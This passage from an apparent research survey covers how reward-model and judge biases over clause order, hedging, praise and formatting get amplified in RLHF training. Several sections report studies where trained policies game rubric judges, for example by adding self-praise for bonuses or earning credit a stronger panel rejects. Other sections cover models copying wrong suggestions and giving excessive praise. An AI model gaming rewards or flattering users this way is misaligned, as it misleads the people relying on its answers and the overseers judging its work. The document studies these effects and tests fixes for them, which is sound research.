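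Varying the order of a rubric's scores seems to matter more than balancing the orders exactly. Xu and colleagues found that judges agreed with human ratings about as well with ten random orders as with ten balanced ones. Three balanced orders produced 70% of the improvement in agreement that all ten produced, and five produced 87%. Repeating the same order ten times produced only 8%. Agreement improved mainly for judges with a strong position bias, since removing that bias doesn't correct a judge's other mistakes.

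None of these methods removes a preference for a clause order inside a response. Let c be a judge's preference for the fault-last sentence and s its preference for first place, both on the Bradley–Terry scale. The judge chooses the fault-last sentence with probability σ(c + s) when that sentence comes first and σ(c − s) when it comes second. If c = 0.5 and s = 1, the probabilities are 82% and 38%, which average 60%. Without the preference for first place, the probability would be 62%. Swapping therefore cancels the preference for first place but leaves nearly all of the preference for the fault-last sentence.

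If c were zero, the average would be exactly 50% for any value of s, so an average that differs reliably from 50% reflects something about the responses. A simple preference for first or second place therefore cannot explain why the judges slightly favoured the original wording in Peng and colleagues' swapped comparisons.

A strong position bias can still make a clause-order preference harder to detect. If c stays at 0.5 and s rises to 3, the probabilities become 97% and 8%, and their average falls to 52%. *OSCAR* (2026) describes the same problem in ranking language models, where leaving position out of the analysis can make a biased judge look insensitive to quality. Estimating c and s separately avoids this if there are enough comparisons in each order.

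Even an accurate estimate of c does not separate the emphasis added by "but" from the effect of where the fault appears in the sentence, so the "although" sentences are still needed.

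## What training on these scores reinforces

Training can turn a slight scoring preference into a strong habit. Controlled experiments support this for formatting and for biases that researchers added to a judge's scores. For the Mandarin "not X, but Y" construction, the evidence is only correlational. For hedge wording and clause order, the claim is an inference, because no published experiment appears to have trained a policy on a scorer with a measured preference about either.

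### How a small gap grows

In RLHF, the policy earns a score r(y) for each response y and pays a penalty for drifting from the frozen starting model. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy gives to a response, π_ref(y) the probability under the starting model, and β the strength of the penalty. For a given prompt, training tries to maximise the average, over the policy's responses, of

r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)).

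At the optimum, this quantity is the same for every response. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving a little probability to the first would raise the average. Calling the common value C and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) · exp(−C/β).

The last factor is the same for all responses, so it cancels in a comparison between two wordings a and b. If a scores δ higher than b, then

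π(a)/π(b) = exp(δ/β) · π_ref(a)/π_ref(b).

Suppose a reward model scores "The proof is elegant, but step three fails" 0.3 points above the version with the clauses swapped, and β is 0.1. The best policy then multiplies the starting model's odds of using the higher-scoring order by e³, or about 20. If the starting model used the two orders equally often, the best policy uses the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time.

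| β | Odds multiplied by | Share if it starts at 50% | Share if it starts at 10% | Share if it starts at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 57% | 13% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 95% | 69% | 17% |
| 0.01 | about 10 trillion | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

*How often the best policy uses the higher-scoring of two wordings when δ = 0.3.*

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 0.3 means that an annotator would choose the higher-scoring wording 57% of the time. A policy that starts out using both wordings equally often will reach the same rate if β, the weight on the KL penalty, is 1. If β is 0.1, the same mild preference leads the policy to use the higher-scoring wording 95% of the time. The penalty does little to prevent this, because moving from 50% to 95% raises the average score by 0.14 and the penalty by only 0.05.

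By the same arithmetic, training can make a policy overconfident without changing any of its answers. Suppose a policy answers half of a set of questions correctly, and training affects only how it words the answers. At first it hedges 20% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones, so 20% of its unhedged answers are wrong. If the reward model subtracts 0.3 for every hedge and β is 0.1, the best policy hedges about 1% of its right answers and 17% of its wrong ones, and 46% of its unhedged answers are wrong. These numbers are invented, but Fein and colleagues found that most reward models penalised hedges about as much on questions they got wrong as on questions they got right.

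### Why real training stops short

The formula describes the end point of unlimited training, but real training runs are short. Moving from even odds to odds of 20 to 1 means raising the natural logarithm of the odds by about 3. If each update raised it by 0.01, the model would use the favoured wording about 73% of the time after 100 updates and about 95% after 300.

A policy also has to produce a wording before training can reinforce it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the growth of a trait with the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits under natural selection. Let s be the amount of the trait in a response and ω the factor by which one update changes that response's probability. If the trait score of each response is fixed, the trait's average level changes by the covariance

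ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

For a trait that is either present or absent, and present in a share p of responses, this works out as

ΔT = p(1 − p) · (average ω with the trait − average ω without it).

If the difference in the brackets is 0.02, a wording with a share of 50% gains 0.5 percentage points in one update. A wording with a share of 1% gains 0.02 percentage points, and one that the policy never uses gains nothing. This is one reason a strong scoring preference for an unusual phrase could have little effect for a long time.

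Differences in content can also reduce the effect of a preference about wording. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the policy writes several responses to each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If the responses vary widely in quality and their rewards have a standard deviation of 1.5, a gap of 0.3 between two wordings shrinks to 0.2. But if all the responses have the same content and half use each wording, those with the favoured wording get +1 and the others get −1, whether the original gap was 0.3 or 0.003. Small preferences about wording should therefore matter most on prompts where the policy's answers are otherwise equally good.

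### Traits that spread without a preference

Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't affect the score, provided it tends to occur in responses that score well for other reasons. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". They trained a half-billion-parameter language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Each prompt included a suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the training run. The researchers then tested how often the model followed a wrong suggestion.

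When suggestions had been right 75% or 90% of the time in training, two of the three runs in each condition produced a model that followed almost every wrong suggestion. At 50%, one of the three runs did. At 10% and 25%, and in a control without suggestions, the effect was close to zero. The control model answered 99% of the test questions correctly, so it could do the arithmetic. In some runs, copying was presumably an easier way to earn the reward early in training.

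This experiment was controlled, but it used a very small model and only three runs per condition. Its implication for hedges is an inference. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) classes a reward as neutral if it depends only on correctness, because the model's stated confidence doesn't affect it. But if a policy's direct answers are right more often than its hedged ones, such a reward will tend to reinforce direct answers, and direct wording may spread to questions where the policy should be unsure.

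### From preference data to reward model to policy

Preference data is a likely source of scoring preferences. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' paired rewrites, a reward model favoured the five features studied (length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness), with an average correlation of +0.36 between the features and its choices. People slightly disfavoured them, with an average correlation of −0.12.

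To look for the source of the reward models' preferences, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs of responses from the training data. When only one response in a pair had a list or similar structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. A reward model could learn to favour both features from these imbalances, but the evidence is correlational. Structure also doesn't fit the pattern of reward models exaggerating human preferences, because people favoured structured rewrites about as often as the models did.

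Optimising a policy against a reward model could exaggerate the annotators' preferences even if the model copied them perfectly. To predict that annotators choose the response with more jargon 54.4% of the time, the model must score it higher by log(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18. At a β of 0.1, this gap multiplies the odds of jargon by 5.8, so a policy that starts with jargon in 50% of its responses would end at 85%. For structure, the gap is 0.64, and the same policy would end above 99%. The calculation assumes that nothing else about the responses affects the score, so these figures are only illustrative.

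In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) directly tested how preference data affects a reward model. They removed every example that contained the format under test, which left about 71,600 preference pairs, then added a small number of pairs in which only the chosen response had the format. They trained a reward model on each mixture and measured how often it favoured a response with the format over the same response without it.

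| Biased pairs added | Reward model favours lists | Reward model favours bold type |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

An addition of 0.14% is only about 100 pairs. The responses in each added pair differed only in format, which made the preference unusually easy to learn, and ordinary preference data rarely isolates a feature so well. But the result makes it plausible that a few hundred consistent choices about hedges or closing praise could give a reward model a strong preference.

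The researchers then used four of these reward models to train policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The starting model wrote five responses to each of 59,000 prompts, and the researchers paired the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest. They set β to 0.1, as in the worked example. All four policies used more lists and bold type than the starting model, which already used both often.

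One of the four reward models was trained without biased pairs and had almost no preference for or against lists, yet the policy trained on it also used more lists. The injected bias therefore cannot explain the whole increase. Hitchhiking could explain the rest if responses with lists also tended to be better in other ways, but the experiment did not test this.

### "Not X, but Y" across training stages

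Peng and colleagues looked for a similar chain from data to policy in the Mandarin construction. In the public preference data for two families of open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, chosen answers contained "not X, but Y" more often than rejected ones, by 14.7% and 26.5%. These percentages come from very small counts:

| Data | Pairs | Chosen answers with the construction | Rejected answers with the construction |
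|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 271,958 | 86 | 75 |
| OLMo 2 | 376,910 | 253 | 200 |

If each of the 161 Tülu answers had been equally likely to be chosen or rejected, a split at least as uneven as 86 to 75 would occur about four times in ten. The OLMo difference is harder to attribute to chance. But after Peng and colleagues adjusted for answer length and the proportion of Chinese text, the odds ratios were 0.95 for Tülu and 1.04 for OLMo, where 1 means no association, and the range of error around each included 1. The datasets also share most of their prompts, so they are not independent tests.

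The researchers then gave the same 1,061 prompts to 12 models from five families, taken from successive stages of training. The construction became more common in all seven comparisons between stages. Five compared a base model with the same model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The increases ranged from 0.015 to 0.165 uses per 10,000 characters. The other two compared models before and after DPO, with increases of 0.154 for Tülu and 0.124 for OLMo.

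Some of these results depend on how the researchers counted. When they excluded truncated answers, OLMo's increase during supervised fine-tuning became a decrease. In another model family, MiMo, a few highly repetitive answers contributed much of the construction's density. Ten of the 12 open models used the construction less than the human reference texts did, whereas the five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as those texts did. The open models' training steps generally did not produce the heavy use found in the commercial models.

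Peng and colleagues describe these findings as observational. Supervised fine-tuning uses no preference scores, so the increases after it must have another cause, such as the example answers. The increases after DPO are consistent with the scoring preference for the original order, but they could equally come from other features of the chosen answers. The researchers propose a controlled follow-up that would change only the preference pairs containing the construction and then repeat the training.

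### Training on a judge with a known bias

The closest thing to such an experiment used other biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, scored each response with an ordinary rubric judge and added a bonus of 0.5 if a second judge detected a chosen feature. The features were specific words, phrases of blessing, praise of the response itself, and a particular format. Because the researchers recorded the ordinary score separately, they could tell when the policy began earning bonuses instead of improving its answers.

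They trained a model with four billion parameters on instruction-following and medical questions, with one bonus at a time. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations:

| Bonus for | Instruction following: starts at step | Odds ratio | Medical: starts at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific words | 116 | 1.09 | 91 | 0.91 |
| Blessing | not exploited | – | 68 | 1.02 |
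| Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 460 | 0.57 |
| Format | 301 | 0.86 | not exploited | – |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means that it was more common in unsuccessful ones. Exploitation generally started later when the odds ratio was lower, as expected from the Price equation, because the ordinary score then favored responses without the feature. There were only six cases, but the pattern also held with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. The researchers suggest that the policy did not exploit the other two bonuses because it so rarely produced the features they rewarded.

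Training on scores biased by the self-praise bonus hurt performance the most, leaving the model worse than it was before training. On a medical benchmark, the starting model scored 42.8, a model trained without any bonus scored 47.4, and the one trained with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1. On an instruction-following test, the corresponding scores were 31.7, 33.3 and 23.7.

The experiment shows that a policy can learn a bias about tone from a judge, but the bonus was large. The researchers counted an ordinary score above 0.5 as a success, so a blessing could add as much to the score as turning a useless answer into an acceptable one. The order preferences that Peng and colleagues measured in judges were slight by comparison. The same method would suit mixed evaluations. An experimenter could give a bonus to feedback that ends with praise, then reduce it from one run to the next to find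 the smallest preference that changes the policy's clause order within a normal training run. Both orders are common in ordinary feedback, so a policy should discover this bonus sooner than one for blessings.

### When the training judge and stronger judges disagree

Nobody knows all of a judge's biases in advance, but researchers can still detect exploitation by having stronger judges score the same responses and keeping those scores out of training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. At regular intervals, they took the rubric criteria that the training judge newly marked as satisfied and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three models rejected.

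| Training judge | Subject | Share rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Science | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | Medicine | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | Science | stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weaker judge, most of the policy's apparent improvement late in training was therefore not real by the panel's standard. The panel can make mistakes, but it had to be unanimous, so these figures are more likely to understate the problem than overstate it. Each combination had only one training run.

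Two of the common errors matter directly for mixed evaluations. In 32.9% of the 53,447 wrongly credited cases, the criterion required two things and the response contained only one. In another 16.6%, the response made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualifier. If a rubric asks for feedback that "acknowledges the elegant argument and states that step three fails", a judge that makes the first error could give full credit for the praise alone. A judge that makes the second could accept "step three fails" where the rubric requires "step three fails when n = 0". Training on such a judge's scores does little to teach a policy to include what was missing.

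Training with a stronger judge reduced these errors but exposed a weakness in the rubrics. In the medical run with that judge, the panel preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original model's for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

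The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Mahmoud and colleagues present this link as a correlation because they did not retrain with different weights. A rubric for feedback on proofs could have the same flaw. If it gives points for acknowledging merits and deducts none for false praise, a policy can raise its score by adding "The proof is elegant" to every reply.

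In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked scores from the training judge and a stronger judge over a longer run, using medical questions unlike those used in training. The training judge's score kept rising and reached 72%. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, and the gap between the two scores grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

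Strictness alone cannot explain why one score fell while the other rose, because a judge that was only stricter would give a lower curve of the same shape. The stronger judge's errors could in principle have changed along with the policy's style. The study is also not fully independent of the previous one, because both come from Scale AI and used GPT-4o-mini as a training judge.

### Confidence and praise in trained models

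Claims that RLHF makes models overconfident often rest on argument rather than measurement. *The Polite Liar* (2025) contends that annotators' bias against uncertainty passes through reward models to policies, which then make assertions by default. This is plausible, but the essay doesn't measure the change in a policy. Leng and colleagues, who tested confidence numbers in reward models, also reported that models trained with RLHF tend to overstate their confidence in their answers. That is closer to direct evidence, though it doesn't concern hedges.

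Overconfidence is not an inevitable result of training. *UCPO* (2026), a paper on training models to express uncertainty, says that fixed rewards for doing so can produce either overconfidence or excessive caution. The direction depends on the details of the reward, and a bias can hide in a formula that appears fair. One scheme in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* gives a model that states confidence c, and is right with probability p, an average reward proportional to

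(pk + 1) · log(ck + 1) − ck,

where k is a positive constant. The reward is highest when c equals p, so honesty is the best strategy. But mistakes in the two directions do not cost the same. With k = 10 and a true probability of 50%, claiming 80% lowers the average reward by about 0.035 on the paper's scale, while claiming 20% lowers it by about 0.071. A model that is still learning to estimate its own accuracy would lose less by guessing too high.

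*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measured excessive praise in finished models. It compared the praise in a response with the amount that the user's contribution deserved, given its quality and what one would expect of that user. For example, praise for solving a simple sum is appropriate for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer. By this measure, praise was excessive in 12.0% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1% from GPT-5.4, 29.0% from Qwen3 30B and 32.3% from DeepSeek V4 Flash.

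The rates varied greatly by subject. Claude's was 0.3% on chemistry questions and 41.9% on moral reasoning. Praise also depended only weakly on merit. The tenth of conversations that deserved the most praise deserved about 200 times as much as the tenth that deserved the least, but GPT-5.4 gave them only about four times as much. The most common kind of excess praise was calling an ordinary contribution insightful or nuanced.

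These figures depend on a judgment about how much praise is too much. Two schoolteachers who labelled responses without training in the method agreed moderately with each other and somewhat less with the researchers. The overall rates also depend on the mix of subjects and users the researchers chose.

Feedback on a proof can address both objective questions, such as whether a step holds, and matters of interpretation, such as whether the proof is elegant. In the tests, which included objective subjects like chemistry, excessive praise was common on matters of interpretation. A model might therefore report a failed step accurately and still call a clumsy proof elegant.

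Vennemeyer and colleagues tested only finished models, so the excess could come from reward models, example answers or ordinary text. Running the same test on a model before and after each stage of training would show when the excess appears. To find out whether the scorer is responsible, researchers would also need to train two copies of the same model on rewards that differ only in how praise is scored.

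## Ways to make the scores more consistent

Developers can try to correct a scoring preference before a policy learns it by editing the reward model, retraining it, having a model judge check its own verdicts, or writing down how a hedge should count. Each approach has reduced some bias in published tests, but no published experiment appears to have tried any of them on clause order in mixed evaluations.

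### Removing a direction from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues edit the final hidden state before it reaches the reward head. To find how a reward model represents a hedge, they collected hidden states for the same answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They averaged each set, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1:

p = (mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻) / ‖mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻‖,

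where h⁺ stands for the hedged answers and h⁻ for the direct ones. They then removed the part of every new hidden state that lies along p:

h_null = h − α (p · h) p.

The number α sets the strength of the removal, and a value of 1 removes that part completely. With a linear reward head W, the score changes by −α (p · h)(W · p). Suppose, with invented numbers, that p · h is 3 for a hedged answer and 1 for the direct version, and that W · p is −0.5. The hedge then lowers the score by (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1 point, and setting α to 1 removes that penalty.

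On the examples that define p, the correction must reduce the average amount a hedge lowers the score to exactly zero, because the two averages differ only along p. The correction therefore has to be tested on other questions. In most cases, Fein and colleagues used about 500 questions per dataset to find p and tested the correction on the rest. They also checked each reward model on RewardBench 2, a general test of how often a model ranks the best response first.

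| Reward model | Hedging penalty before | Penalty after | RewardBench 2 before | RewardBench 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 | 69.8% | 69.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 | 89.4% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 | 85.4% | 86.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 | 79.8% | 79.6% |
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 | 26.4% | 24.2% |

*Penalties are in percentage points of accuracy.*

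The edit also made the scores depend more on whether the reward model could answer the question correctly. After the edit, Skywork-Llama-8B gave the direct version of the right answer a higher score than the hedged one 65.4% of the time on MMLU questions it answered correctly, and 33.7% of the time on questions it got wrong. Before the edit, both figures were above 98%.

The drawback is a weaker preference for direct answers when directness is justified. In about a third of the MMLU cases where Skywork-Llama-8B could identify the right answer, the hedged version now scored higher than the direct one, which violates the recommended ranking.

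The edit can also shrink the gaps between scores. On RewardBench 2, Skywork-Qwen-8B's average gap between chosen and rejected responses fell from 10.68 to 7.64, and another Skywork model's fell from 20.22 to 5.23. Dividing every gap by four has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β, the weight of the drift penalty, by four. Training could therefore become much weaker even though the rankings hardly change. GRPO would cancel most of this effect because it rescales rewards within each group.

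Partial removal sometimes works better than complete removal. When Fein and colleagues completely removed the directions for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence, the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-8B's favoured label and its accuracy rose from 0.182 to 0.386. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation fell from 0.350 to 0.129, probably because the model's response to the labels already carried useful information. When they removed the directions at half strength, it was 0.353.

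Projection did not work for sycophancy. The researchers removed the direction that separates agreeing with a user's suggested answer from disagreeing with it. On BigBench, this reduced how often Skywork-Qwen-8B followed wrong suggestions from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also reduced how often the model followed right ones from 57.0% to 16.8%. On grade-school maths, AllenAI-Llama-8B followed wrong suggestions more often than before. The direction for agreement seems to also carry information that the reward model needs.

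The closest results to clause order are those for the order of options in a question, and they are mixed. Removing the direction that separates "correct option first" from "correct option last" cut DeBERTa's accuracy gap on maths from 37.2 to 8.7 points. Skywork-Llama-8B's gap fell only from 24.3 to 19.1 points, and many of the smaller gaps on other datasets barely changed.

### Retraining on reversed pairs

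If a reward model learned to favour a feature from annotators' choices, training it on pairs where only the rejected response has that feature may weaken the preference. For vagueness, for example, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the original training data in which neither response was vague and had GPT-4o rewrite only the rejected response to make it vague. They added ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, a public collection of human comparisons, so that the new examples would not dominate, and fine-tuned the reward models on the mixture.

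Average miscalibration, the rate of disagreement with the human majority, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Scores on RewardBench stayed about the same. The average hides large differences between features:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The two increases may have occurred because retraining pushed the reward models further from human choices. It trained them to avoid both features, although they had not favoured either one more often than people did. Developers should measure a preference, including its direction, before trying to reverse it.

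These examples are not strict minimal pairs, because the chosen response was already better for other reasons and the rewrite made the rejected one even worse. A reward model trained on them can learn that vagueness is bad, but it sees no examples in which the vague answer should be preferred. That may be acceptable for vagueness, but it would be a mistake for clause order, since neither order is always better.

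### Judges that check their own verdicts

Model judges can correct some biases without retraining. Yin and colleagues compared two ways to do this. One adds a warning about a named bias to the judge's instructions. In the other, which they call self-debiasing, the judge gives a verdict, checks it for signs of bias, and then decides again.

Self-debiasing improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of three judges and seven biases. When the right answers were tentative and the wrong ones assertive, it raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 92.4% to 96.2%, Gemma's from 92.8% to 96.2%, and Claude's from 99.0% to 99.4%. The exception was position bias in gpt-oss-120b, which became slightly less likely to give the same verdict when the order of the answers was swapped.

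A warning worked better than self-debiasing against invented citations. Claude Opus 4.6 initially chose the wrong answer in 106 of 500 cases. The warning corrected 62 of these and self-debiasing corrected 28. In its critiques, Claude typically recognised that the citation was fake but still concluded that the verdict was unbiased, because the answer was relevant to the question. Knowing which bias to expect therefore helps, though for some biases a general request to look for any bias did nearly as well.

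Another option is to train a separate critic to detect biased verdicts and explain the problem. Yang, Bao and colleagues trained such critics in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025), using about 1,670 worked examples from a stronger model. In a test where right answers had a negative tone and wrong ones a positive tone, the eight-billion-parameter critic raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 64.4% to 86.6% and GPT-4o's from 82.4% to 85.2%. But when Yin and colleagues tried the same critic on three biases it had not been trained on, it lowered accuracy in five of nine cases.

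The tests of self-debiasing cannot rule out overcorrection. In the confidence test, a judge that always chose the tentative answer would score 100%. Yang, Bao and colleagues guarded against this problem by building test sets with the opposite pattern, such as one in which the longer answer was always right. A critic trained only on yes-or-no labels got none of those right, while the one trained on explanations remained accurate. Self-checking judges need a similar test in which the assertive answer is right.

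Self-debiasing also adds a critique and a second verdict to every comparison, so large evaluations need more compute. The new tests of confidence, citations and formatting all used factual or mathematical questions, so the gains may not carry over to judging how helpful feedback is.

### A rule for answering or abstaining

A scorer can also apply an explicit rule. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, give a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. As with the earlier points for true and false claims, answering pays only if its average value, p − λ(1 − p), is above zero, where p is the probability of being right:

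p > λ / (1 + λ).

The threshold is 50% when λ = 1 and about 91% when λ = 10.

Telling models the penalty for a wrong answer had little effect when Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 of the leading models of 2025 with penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong, although a penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence.

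Training with the penalty worked much better. The table shows results for a four-billion-parameter model on hard mathematics problems.

| Penalty λ in training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The mild penalty nearly halved the errors and reduced the share of correct answers by one percentage point. The severe penalty reduced that share by about 26 points. In a separate experiment on logic puzzles, a penalty of 20 led a smaller model to abstain on every puzzle.

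### Rules for hedged answers

Graders also need a rule for hedged answers such as "I'm not sure, but I think the answer is 53," which a rule for "I don't know" doesn't cover. SimpleQA, a benchmark that OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), ignores the hedge. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a model compares each answer with a reference and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A wrong answer that begins "it is possible that" is still incorrect, and EvalScope's *SimpleQA* page notes that a hedged answer can be marked correct if it includes the right information. This method satisfies the recommended ranking but gives no credit for a hedge that warns the reader about a mistake.

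A newer version, SimpleQA Verified, keeps the three marks. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* describes it as a set of 1,000 questions that addresses incorrect labels and repetition in the original. The value of abstaining depends on who runs it. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page shows a prompt that tells models to guess, and reports the plain share of correct answers, which amounts to λ = 0. Google's method uses an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share correct among all questions and the share correct among attempted ones. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and a the share attempted, then

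F1 = 2c / (1 + a),

and one more guess raises the score when its chance of being right is above F1/2. A model with an F1 of 0.6 therefore gains from any guess that is more than 30% likely to be right.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, is more favourable to hedges. The October 2025 version lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of errors (OpenAI, 2025). Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline in an earlier version, which makes it a default that context can override. OpenAI announced a further revision in December 2025 in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025).

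A general principle still leaves a judge to decide which hedges are appropriate. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) therefore give a model grader both the Model Spec and a short rubric for each prompt. To check the rubrics, they compare the grader's verdicts with human labels of whether sample responses comply. Developers could check a rule about hedges in the same way.

The rule also has to define hedging. A judge prompt in *Jagged Judges* (2026) counts opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty and caveats as hedging. That definition may suit a study of how firmly a response argues for a position. Used to score feedback, it could classify "The proof is elegant, but step three fails" as hedged, although the sentence expresses no doubt.

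To give hedges a useful role, a rule can assign points to five outcomes. These values are invented:

| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Right, direct | +1 |
| Right, hedged | +0.6 |
| No answer | 0 |
| Wrong, hedged | −0.6 |
| Wrong, direct | −3 |

If p is the probability that the answer is right, a hedged answer scores 0.6p − 0.6(1 − p) = 1.2p − 0.6 on average, and a direct one scores p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3. Abstaining is best when p is below 50%, hedging is best between 50% and about 86%, and a direct answer is best above that. Hedging is best in the middle range because it reduces the penalty for a mistake by 80% but the reward for a right answer by only 40%. If it reduced both by the same proportion, it would never be best.

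Applying these points requires knowing whether the answer is right, and hedging is a poor indicator of that. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that 64.0% of models' hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of their unhedged ones, and that 75.3% of all wrong answers had no hedge.

### When a correction moves the problem

Removing one of a reward model's preferences can make a policy exploit another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B and subtracted points for length. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels.

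| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction worked. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes in both. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedges, which reward models already score lower. However, the rise in confidence was small, and shorter answers may also have lowered accuracy in other ways.

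They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can certify a correction. They keep the reward model, the correction and the test data the same and vary only the policy's starting model. Depending on that model, training can produce a real improvement, an improvement with a side effect, a new bias or an overcorrection. For example, a policy can raise its score by dropping hedges only if it hedges to begin with.

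Removing one bias can strengthen another under GRPO, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group. If removing an order preference lowers that standard deviation from 1.5 to 1, a remaining preference of 0.3 points against hedges grows from 0.2 to 0.3 after rescaling.

Developers should test the corrected reward model by briefly training a policy on it, or by using it to pick the best of many responses, with at least two different starting models. They should then measure correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, along with any change in the scale of the scores. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough to rule out a new bias. Their survey includes the projection method, which Lamparth and Fein helped develop.

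### Searching for unknown biases

These checks cover only the features that someone has thought to measure. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use language models to propose others. The search has five steps:

1. A language model examines responses and their scores and suggests features that might raise the score.
2. Another model makes small edits to responses to add or remove each feature.
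3. The reward model scores both versions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges which is better.
4. The search keeps features that the reward model favours and the judge does not, and a language model proposes variations on them.
5. The researchers test the survivors on new prompts, with three different models making the edits.

The search produced 17 final candidates when run on Skywork-Llama-8B across 20 topics, and 10 of them passed a test on unseen prompts. One candidate was putting three spaces between words, which the search reached through typing errors and doubled words. In a follow-up test, the reward model scored invented details about fictitious events an average of 2.52 points higher, while the judge favoured them only 15.6% of the time.

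Some preferences depended on the topic. Adding a list changed the score by only 0.02 points across a broad set of prompts but raised it by 2.30 points when users asked for a how-to guide. A search for order effects should therefore include prompts that ask for feedback.

The method would miss any bias that the reward model shares with the judge. It also looks for features that make a response worse, so to find clause-order effects, researchers would need to look instead for edits that change the score when readers consider the two versions equally good.

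### Minimal pairs for clause order

Projection, retraining and self-checking could all be applied to clause order, but each needs examples that separate position from emphasis. For projection, the two sets of hidden states could come from these sentences:

| Fault last | Praise last |
|---|---|
| The proof is elegant, although step three fails. | Step three fails, although the proof is elegant. |
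| Although the proof is elegant, step three fails. | Although step three fails, the proof is elegant. |

Each column has one sentence with the fault as its main point and one with the praise, so emphasis should largely cancel when the experimenter averages the hidden states. If the experimenter used only "but" sentences, removing the direction could also erase a difference in emphasis that should affect the score. A few hundred such sets, with varied merits and faults, would match the amount of data that worked for hedges. The gain may be smaller than it was for hedges, given the uneven results for the order of options.

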